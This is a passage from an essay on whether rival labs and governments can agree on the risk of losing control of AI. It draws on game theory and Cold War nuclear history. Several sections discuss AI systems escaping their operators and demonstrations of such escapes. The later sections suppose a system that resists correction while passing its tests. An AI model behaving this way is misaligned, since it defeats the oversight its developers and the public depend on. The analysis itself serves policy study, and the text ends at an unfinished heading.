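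Much of the disagreement seems to come from the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of other large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Participants searched for a "crux", an event by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. One of the best they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that beliefs about AI risk are partly social.

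The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually stubborn. Rosenberg (2025) presented the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* as an exploration of the limits of such debates. Still, two governments seem unlikely to do better, since the participants had no secrets to protect and little to win.

Lack of knowledge may explain some of the spread in estimates among researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. But lack of exposure does not explain why sceptics who had just spent 80 hours on the subject remained sceptical. Each camp may also suspect the other of ignorance. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's worries about AI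 came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

Opinion shifts over years. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Individual forecasters seem to change their views more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared 264 people's ratings, given nine months apart, of how much AI would affect society by 2040. About three quarters had moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

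### What leaders say in public

States, not researchers, decide how to race. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger as they perceive it, and cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that the perceived danger is rising. But polls of voters and a president's own statements are both weak evidence of what the president believes.

In September 2026, Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen (Reuters, cited in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Later that month, Xi told the White House summit that AI must always stay under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Xi's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, then called for joint "guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026), but neither he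 nor Trump nor Xi gave a probability.

Some people closer to the technology sound far more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that month that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay on slowing down AI shows how little such warnings can achieve. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering (The News International, 2026, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*). Chinese experts quoted in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, thought that Americans for and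 against slowing down shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

Within three weeks, Chinese officials rejected an American's alarm about AI and called for restraints on the technology. A government that is very worried and does not want to lose access to chips could have made both statements, but so could one that is hardly worried and would like the leader in the race to slow down.

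### When honest people have to agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, their estimates must be equal. This holds even if they have not shared the evidence behind their estimates.

Suppose two labs both start with a 20% estimate that a new training method will produce a system that escapes control. Each runs its own test, which sounds an alarm 80% of the time if the method is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. Lab A's test sounds the alarm, so A raises its estimate to 50%. Lab B's test stays quiet, so B lowers its estimate to about 6%. Each then tells the other its estimate and nothing else. Since both know how the tests work, each can infer the other's test result from that estimate. The two results cancel out, and both labs return to 20%. Before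 they spoke, B was below the danger threshold and would have raced. Now they are in a stag hunt, and a joint pause is possible.

To prove the theorem, let A's estimate be x and B's be y, and consider all the situations consistent with their common knowledge. A might have seen different evidence in different situations, but its estimate must be x in every one, or x would not be common knowledge. The chance of danger across the set is therefore x. The same argument for B gives y. Because A and B started from the same prior, they must assign the same chance of danger to the same set, so x equals y.

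*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two people with the same prior could reach agreement. They announce their estimates, revise them after hearing each other's, and announce them again. If each could have seen only a finite number of different things, they reach the same estimate after a finite number of rounds. In one of the paper's examples, they repeat their original estimates for many rounds, with no visible progress, and then suddenly agree.

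The agreed estimate can still leave out much of what the two know. Suppose two labs' AI agents will work together, and the combination is dangerous only if the labs used different versions of a safety protocol. Each lab knows its own version and thinks the other is equally likely to have used either. Both announce 50%, agree at once, and learn nothing, although comparing versions would have settled the matter. (This depends on the odds being exactly even. If one version were more common, each lab's estimate would give away which version it had used.)

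### Different starting points

Two labs that disagree about AI may not share a prior. Aumann's proof requires a shared prior, and economists have often assumed that rational people's estimates differ only because they have seen different things. Stephen Morris argued in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that rationality does not require this. The rules of probability determine how to revise a belief, but not which belief to start with. Two people who start with different beliefs about a coin can come to agree after watching it land a thousand times, but nobody has that kind of experience of losing control of advanced AI.

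Without a common prior, the same evidence can even widen the gap between two people's estimates. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among the worried. Suppose a sceptic and a worried person with those estimates see a test result that they agree is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 1% and the worried person's to 77%, widening the gap from 25 percentage points to 76.

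Raising the sceptic's estimate to the 10% danger threshold would take evidence 111 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. Lowering the worried person's estimate to 10% would take evidence only three times as likely if the technology were safe as if it were dangerous. So if both sides trust the evidence, it is much easier to persuade the worried person to race than the sceptic to stop. People may also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, which would slow convergence further.

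The theorem also requires the two estimates to be common knowledge. Public statements can help with this, and some people make them for that reason. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, and 1,170 other employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement on tools for slowing AI. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". But the statement doesn't reveal how large each signer or their employer estimates the danger to be.

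### Why a rival might misstate its estimate

If two governments announced their estimates, each would have reasons to lie and would know that the other did too. James Fearon made the same problem central to the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why they so often fail to find it.

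Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Both would then prefer any division that gives the first state between 0.4 and 0.6 to a war. Now suppose the first state has secretly improved its army and puts its chance of winning at 80%, while the second still puts it at 50%. The first wants at least 0.7 and the second will concede at most 0.6, so they may fight. The first state could say its army is stronger, but it would say so even if that were false, to get better terms. If it proved its strength by revealing its plans, it could lose the advantage. An AI lab with alarming test records is in a similar position, because the records that show a system is dangerous may also show rivals what the system can do and how.

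Rivals in an AI race may want to look either more or less worried than they are, depending on the situation, whereas generals nearly always want to look strong.

A frightened side may hide its fear so that its rival doesn't expect it to yield. In the game of chicken, where the risk is 5% if one side builds alone and 20% if both hurry, a side gets a payoff of 0.50 if it convinces its rival that it will never back down, and −1.40 if it seems sure to back down. Feigning confidence could therefore be worth the difference of 1.90, which is more than the value of winning safely.

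A worried side may also be tempted to sound unworried in the hope of being paid to pause. A rival that suspects this may refuse to pay even when the other side really does see little danger, so they make no deal.

A leader may instead exaggerate the danger to slow its rivals down. A side that puts the risk at 5% expects −0.45 from a joint race and 0.50 from racing alone. Frightening its rival into a pause would gain it 0.95, but the rival would pause only if it expected the leader to pause too. Chinese commentators saw this motive in Amodei's essay. He may well have been sincere, but the chip restrictions he asked for would have helped his side even if he wasn't.

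A warning is evidence of alarm only if an unalarmed speaker would be less likely to give it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that an American lab's chief is truly alarmed, and an alarmed chief would certainly issue a warning. If an unalarmed chief would do so half the time, hearing the warning should raise Beijing's estimate to 57%. If an unalarmed chief would always issue one too, the estimate should stay at 40%. Cheap talk in arms races has this weakness, which here affects reassurances as well as warnings.

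Fearon also found that two states can fight without any disagreement, because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Sharing their estimates honestly would not solve that problem.

### What a rival's racing reveals

If a side can't trust what its rival says, it might judge the rival by its actions. A rival that keeps building seems to see little danger. Similarly, a long-standing explanation of war holds that wars begin when both sides are optimistic about winning.

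Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay challenged this in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They argued that a state should become less confident when it sees that its enemy is also willing to fight, because the enemy may have encouraging information of its own. They proved that two rational states with a common prior would not go to war out of mutual optimism if either could avoid war by settling. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that one state can usually start a war alone, and that mutual optimism can then cause war.

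An AI race is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's case. One side cannot bring about a joint pause by stopping alone, so both may race even if they have learned all they can from each other's behaviour. But Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is still useful for two labs that each think their own system is safe and the other's is dangerous. Each should ask why the other is so confident and what its own engineers might have missed.

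Racing is poor evidence of confidence, though, because a frightened side may race too. In the four-payoff game, a side that puts the danger at 30% will race if it thinks its rival is less than 26% likely to pause. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees described a similar situation from the inside. They feared that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it, and wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

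Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is alarmed, and then sees B race. An unworried rival would always race, so what A should conclude depends on how often an alarmed one would. If alarmed rivals race only 10% of the time, A should lower its estimate to 9%. If they race 90% of the time because they trust nobody, A learns almost nothing and should lower its estimate only to 47%.

A race could continue because rivals misjudge each other's fears. If A believes that an alarmed rival would usually stop, it will conclude from B's racing that B is unafraid, and may give up on cooperating with a rival that shares its fears. B may be drawing the same conclusion about A. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people privately doubt what they are doing but take everyone else's conduct as a sign of conviction.

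Pausing reveals much more than racing does about a side's estimate of the odds of losing control. In the four-payoff game, no side with an estimate below 10% would pause without payment. If a side paused while thinking its rival was only 50% likely to pause too, its estimate would have to be at least 18.2%. The rival could infer this without trusting anything the side said, unless it suspected that the side had paused only because it was short of chips or money.

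## What did nuclear rivals know in common, and how did they learn it?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put them at no more than about 1 in 100. The two men were on the same side and had sat in the same meetings. They agreed about what a nuclear war would do, and both wanted to avoid one.

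Deterrence depended on what the nuclear rivals agreed about. A leader who expected the enemy's second strike to destroy his country had good reason not to attack, even if the two sides disagreed about the chance of war. In the AI race, rivals disagree about the chance of disaster itself. In the four-payoff game, a side that was 90% sure of disaster would pause if it saw even a 1.2% chance of its rival pausing too. A leader considering an attack on a country with a secure second strike could be close to that certain of disaster, but most estimates of the chance of losing control of AI are far lower.

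The superpowers eventually both knew what nuclear weapons did and which forces could retaliate. They never had a common estimate of how likely war was, and each spent the Cold War guessing at the other's intentions and war plans.

### How the consequences became common knowledge

The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world what one bomb could do to a city. Within a year the American strategist Bernard Brodie had concluded that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars rather than win them. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. That order is better evidence of what he believed than his remark to a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves.

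Open-air tests added to this knowledge, and no government could keep the results to itself. In March 1954 the American Castle Bravo test in the Pacific released 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996). Debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan later that year.

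Less than two weeks after the Bravo test, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the destruction of world civilization. His rivals in the Kremlin made him take it back, because party doctrine held that only capitalism would perish. Nikita Khrushchev, who had joined the attack on him, told the party congress two years later that war was not inevitable. So Soviet leaders seem to have understood the consequences of such a war for some time before they could safely say so, and until they said so, Washington could not be sure they understood.

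The rivals found it harder to establish which forces would survive an attack, because both sides hid their weapons. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged this belief. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing an attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first.

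Gilpatric's speech turned something the Americans knew into something both sides knew they both knew. This did not immediately make the world safer. Many historians think the public exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the following year.

In the crisis that followed, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took around twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". It let leaders explain themselves quickly, but it couldn't make the other side believe them. The Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear weapons during the crisis, for use against an invasion. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats the crisis as part of a longer shift from threats of all-out war, which were too dangerous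 to be credible, to treaties limiting the arsenals.

The most important of those treaties, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, took some persuasion. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only speed up the arms race. Kosygin thought it absurd to object to defence. Five years later, the two countries signed the treaty and limited themselves to two small defensive sites each, which left most of their cities open to attack. They also promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance. Each country could now see that the other was vulnerable, and knew that the other could see the same about it.

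At Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Like the cook's announcement in the barbecue puzzle, their statement told nobody a new fact. It was the first time the leaders of both countries had said this together, forty years after Hiroshima.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. One of them, RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), contrasts the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in America's lead. According to RAND, the treaty succeeded because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to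 keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

### The same earthquakes, counted twice

Anyone could see what a nuclear bomb did to a city. Whether one country could detect another's secret tests was a more technical question, and in 1958 the rival governments brought their scientists together to try to settle it.

The Soviet Union had just announced a halt to its own tests. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Eisenhower called the halt a gimmick, since the Soviets had finished a very large series of tests nine days earlier. He wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks, while Khrushchev thought a test ban was a matter for politicians. Khrushchev gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville described it in *Policing a Nuclear Test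 Ban* as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

The hard part was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The experts had data from only one such nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada. The Soviets proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts, and two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The delegations settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, meant to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. They reported that the system was technically feasible, and treaty negotiations began that October.

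The agreement broke down after the United States carried out more underground tests that same month, in a series called Hardtack II. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new results were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The new results suggested that the Geneva system would work only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data.

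When scientists from the two sides met again in late 1959, they split almost entirely by nationality, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. None of the Soviet scientists would defend the American seismograph, which none of the Americans would criticize. The two delegations also fitted different lines relating seismic magnitude to yield in kilotons for the same explosions.

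| | Agreed in 1958 | American view, 1959 | Soviet view, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | none | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | none | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than that | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons. Below that, the difference between them grows as the explosion gets smaller, and a government that wanted to cheat would choose small explosions. Part of the difference came from a real scientific question about how to treat readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where seismic waves arrive weakly. The Americans included those readings in their averages, which made explosions look smaller, while the Soviets left them out.

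The Americans also presented a theory that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Politics does not fully explain support for the theory, because the two Americans who argued for it were Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who strongly supported one.

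Later measurements contradicted each side on some point. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the cavity theory, though the effect was smaller than 300-fold. But the Americans had greatly overestimated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. The US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number had proved to be about zero.

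The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where both sides agreed they could detect them, but not underground. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The dispute did bring seismology a great deal of funding, and by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as Washington had demanded in 1963. Richards and Zavales think the scientists had an impossible job, because they had to say both how good detection was and whether it was good enough, which is a political question about how much undetected cheating a country can tolerate.

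### Nuclear winter

In 1983 American and Soviet scientists reported that a large nuclear war might do more damage through smoke than through blast. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail even in countries that nobody had bombed. An American team, which modeled a single column of air, named this "nuclear winter". In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov were the first to simulate it with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. They assumed 150 million tonnes of smoke, from about a third of the two arsenals, and found that temperatures on land would fall far below freezing. Aleksandrov studied the problem on American supercomputers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016).

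Nuclear winter is the nuclear danger most like losing control of AI. A country that attacked with enough weapons could starve its own people even if its enemy never fired back, and scientists had to estimate the damage from models.

The agreement between the two countries' scientists was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the Soviet group took its assumptions about fires and smoke largely from Western studies and adapted an old Western model. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, Moscow officially described the effects as certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted large uncertainties. The CIA also found no sign that the researchers were working with the organizations that designed Soviet weapons. In 1986 two American climate scientists argued that the cooling would be much milder than the first studies had suggested, and researchers still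 disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

Both leaders nevertheless took the idea seriously. Reagan told the *New York Times* in 1985 that a nuclear war might have no winner "because we would wipe out the earth as we know it", and Gorbachev later called the research a great stimulus to act. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) quote both men in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* and conclude that the theory helped to end the arms race. They model nuclear winter themselves, and the quotations show that the leaders believed the theory but not that it changed what they did. Gorbachev also faced a failing economy and, from 1986, the Chernobyl disaster, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. It seems safer to say that the research gave two leaders who already wanted to cut their arsenals a reason to do so that neither had to treat as the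 other's propaganda.

### One bomb, two sets of instruments

The third episode concerned a much smaller question, and the scientists largely answered it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, during which the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations because some Soviet tests produced seismic waves that looked too large for explosions within the limit.

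The explanation lay mostly in the rock. The hot upper mantle beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, and the cooler rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does not. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two sites:

- Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Kazakhstan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A test in Kazakhstan at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. For that magnitude, the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. The Americans had a warning of this as early as 1965, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska. They corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

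Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that false claims of Soviet cheating came from poor allowance for geology. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presented the opposing case that distant seismographs were not accurate enough to police the treaty. The US government preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. The method required access to the other side's test site.

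In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories proposed an experiment to settle the matter. They would explode one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and both sides would measure both explosions on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The tests took place in August and September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated from seismic waves alone that the Soviet explosion yielded 113 kilotons, well below the limit, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*.

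The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The two countries had also begun to share data from their test programmes for the first time. But van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that verification was never the main obstacle. They say the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and exaggerated the uncertainties to put off a complete ban. Paine worked for a group that campaigned against testing, but the Bush administration's later response supports the argument. With the measurement problem largely solved, the administration said it would need an undefined period of experience with the treaty before considering any further limits.

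The joint experiment succeeded where the 1959 talks had failed, partly because the question was narrower. In 1959 the scientists were arguing about whether there should be a treaty at all. By the time of the experiment, both sides had accepted 150 kilotons as the limit, and their instruments measured the same explosion.

### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. American physicists had to estimate the odds of this catastrophe without being able to observe it first.

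Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had come out above about three in a million. That is a very cautious danger threshold of the kind in the race game. It implies that the disaster would be about 333,000 times as bad as winning would be good. Compton set it while racing Nazi Germany, so fear of a terrible rival does not always push a threshold up. Bethe disliked the story because he thought the chance had been zero.

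Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test. Very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, so the reaction dies out if losses exceed gains at every temperature. Even under pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would fuse, losses exceeded gains by a factor of at least 1.6. The three physicists still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

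Germany had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not promise him that a chain reaction could never run out of control. He also recalled that Hitler did not like the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. Neither country knew that the other was worried. The Americans settled the question alone and in secret, and since the answer was reassuring, they never had to persuade a rival to stop.

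The Castle Bravo test shows how much they were relying on a calculation. Its designers wrongly thought that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, so the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had predicted. An error that large in the calculation they relied on could have used up its margin of 1.6, though its pessimistic assumptions gave some protection. Nobody has even a rough equation for the risk of losing control of AI, which is one reason experts' estimates of it differ so much more.

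### What each side got wrong about the other

The shared knowledge may have been less firm than the history so far suggests. In his 1977 essay *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, the historian Richard Pipes cited Soviet military writings, the country's large civil defence programme and its heavy missiles as evidence. If he was right, the two sides did not even agree on the consequences of a nuclear war. Other American experts thought the writings were what any general staff would produce, since its job is to plan to win.

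Some of the best evidence came out only after the Cold War. A Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, told American interviewers about a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defence minister more than once whether this was definitely only an exercise. The Americans who were arguing about Soviet doctrine in 1977 could buy books in which Soviet generals wrote about victory, but Brezhnev showed his fear in private. Many of those Americans might have worried less if they had seen it.

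In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise attack, and during the exercise Soviet forces put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not really expected war. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers concluded that the fear might well have been real and that the United States had run a serious risk without noticing. Historians still disagree about whether the fear was real.

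Both sides knew that a war would be ruinous, but that shared knowledge gave little protection against this kind of danger. A government that believes an attack is hours away may fire first, because it no longer thinks it can choose peace. Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. He had assumed they knew his intentions were peaceful, but the two sides had never shared that knowledge.

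### Where the comparison with AI fails

Even when this common knowledge was strongest, it kept the superpowers from using their weapons but not from building more, and the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. The two countries could race for decades and still avoid disaster because the danger lay mainly in using the bombs. With AI, the danger of losing control may come from building a system or running it for the first time, so rivals would have to hold back much earlier.

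It is also harder to say where that stage is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously. Hatz's review adds that AI is software, that private companies build most of it, and that nothing like Hiroshima has produced a worldwide consensus about its dangers. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it is instructive to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks that nuclear-style governance might suit AI that poses grave risks, takes large resources to build and depends on equipment that outsiders can monitor. But such governance would help governments enforce an agreement more than it would help them agree on the danger. According to Hatz,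 RAND's researchers doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

Loss of control also has no retaliator. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that the world survived the last arms race because the weapon itself made war irrational, and that AI has no such safety valve. There is a further problem, which concerns what each side can learn. In a nuclear standoff, each government wanted its enemy to know that it could hit back, so it had a reason to announce its submarines and parade its missiles. Nobody gains in that way from advertising that an AI system might escape, and a developer with alarming test records has reasons to hide them. (Some strategists would create a retaliator by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects.)

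No one can safely run a full-scale test of whether people can lose control of a very powerful AI system, because if they did lose control, the test would itself be the disaster. Governments could learn what nuclear weapons would do in a war by exploding hundreds of them in the open air, without starting a war. AI researchers have to rely on smaller tests and models. The Geneva experts also had to do this when they tried to design a worldwide monitoring system using data from a single 1.7-kiloton explosion, as did the scientists who studied nuclear winter.

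Finally, a failing AI project may look like a successful one until late. Bravo's designers knew within minutes that it had gone wrong, and people in Japan knew within weeks. An AI system that would one day resist correction might first pass its tests, earn a great deal of money and put its developer ahead. The developer would then have good reason to feel confident when it most needed to stop, and its rivals would see only that they were losing the race.

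## Could a demonstration persuade both sides at once?

A demonstration shows people an AI system escaping its operators' control. It may be a staged test or an accident. Nuclear tests similarly showed people what the bomb could do. To stop a race, a demonstration has to raise both sides' risk estimates above the danger threshold, and it has to be public, so that each side knows the other has seen it.

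### How strong the evidence has to be

The strength of a piece of evidence is how likely the evidence would be if the danger were real, divided by how likely it would be if the danger were not real. To update its estimate, a side converts the estimate into odds, multiplies the odds by this ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose the two sides that openly disagree, with A at 2% and B at 30%, both see a test result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. B's odds go from 3/7 to 15/7, so its estimate rises to 68%. A's odds go from 2/98 to 10/98, so its estimate rises to 9.3%. A's estimate has more than quadrupled, but it is still below the 10% threshold, so A still races and B therefore does too.

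| Strength of the evidence | A, starting at 2% | B, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 39% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 68% |
| 5.4 | 10% | 70% |
| 10.9 | 18.2% | 82% |

A needs a ratio of about 5.4 to reach the threshold, but at that ratio it would pause only if it were certain that B would too. At 10.9, A would pause if there were an even chance that B would.

This assumes that both sides interpret the evidence the same way. If B gives it a ratio of 5 and A gives it only 1.5, B's estimate rises to 68% and A's only to 3%. More evidence would eventually help. Two independent results with a ratio of 5 would take A to 34%. At 1.5 each, A would need five independent results, and five reports of the same fault would count as little more than one.

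After a public demonstration, each side knows that the other has seen it, but not what the other concluded from it. If B suspects that A was not persuaded, B will expect A to keep racing.

### When danger looks like power

An AI system that breaks out of a secure test also shows that it is very good at breaking into things, so a government might want one like it. Suppose the demonstration doubles the value A places on winning, W, from 1 to 2. The danger threshold, W/(W + D), then rises from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18%, and the ratio needed to bring A to that threshold doubles to 10.9.

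A frightening demonstration can even turn a cautious side into a racer. A side that put the danger at 12% would have kept a pause it trusted. If a demonstration with a ratio of 1.5 lifts its estimate to 17% but also doubles the prize, it is more afraid than before and would now break the pause. (If the demonstration also doubled the perceived cost of a disaster, the threshold would stay at 10%.)

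Something like this already happens with investors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors hear as a story about how powerful they are (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

### Why doubters discount it

A doubter who gives a rival's alarming test a ratio of only 1.5 may have good reason. Suppose a test ends in an escape half the time if the danger is real and a tenth of the time if it is not, so that a single escape has a ratio of 5. If the doubter suspects that the lab ran ten such tests and published only the most alarming, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because at least one escape in ten tests is almost certain if the danger is real but still 65% likely if it is not.

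Suspicion of outright fakery has a similar effect. If the doubter thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab rigged a single test to produce an escape, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.1. The doubter could also suspect people outside the labs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that somebody who wanted to keep restrictions on AI in place could cause incidents on purpose.

The lab can avoid selective reporting by announcing ten tests in advance and publishing all ten results. Four escapes would then be about 18 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, which would raise A's estimate from 2% to 27%. But a single escape would be about 40 times as likely if the danger is not real, so the lab has to risk producing strong evidence against the danger. The result is believable partly because the lab accepts that risk.

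A rival that suspects fakery can try to reproduce the result on its own computers rather than trust anybody. A sceptical rival can also design the test itself and write down beforehand which result would change its estimate, and by how much, so that it can't easily call the result trivial afterwards. But a government determined to race could set a test that no system would ever fail.

Replication is difficult in the present race, though, because Chinese models may not be advanced enough to show the danger. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered in September 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He said that China's developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports him adding that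 perhaps only the American companies know how sophisticated their own models are (*华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”*, 2026). It is reasonable to doubt evidence one can't inspect, but this means that China would have to race to find out whether it should stop, unless American labs let Chinese researchers test their models.

### What people made of the real ones

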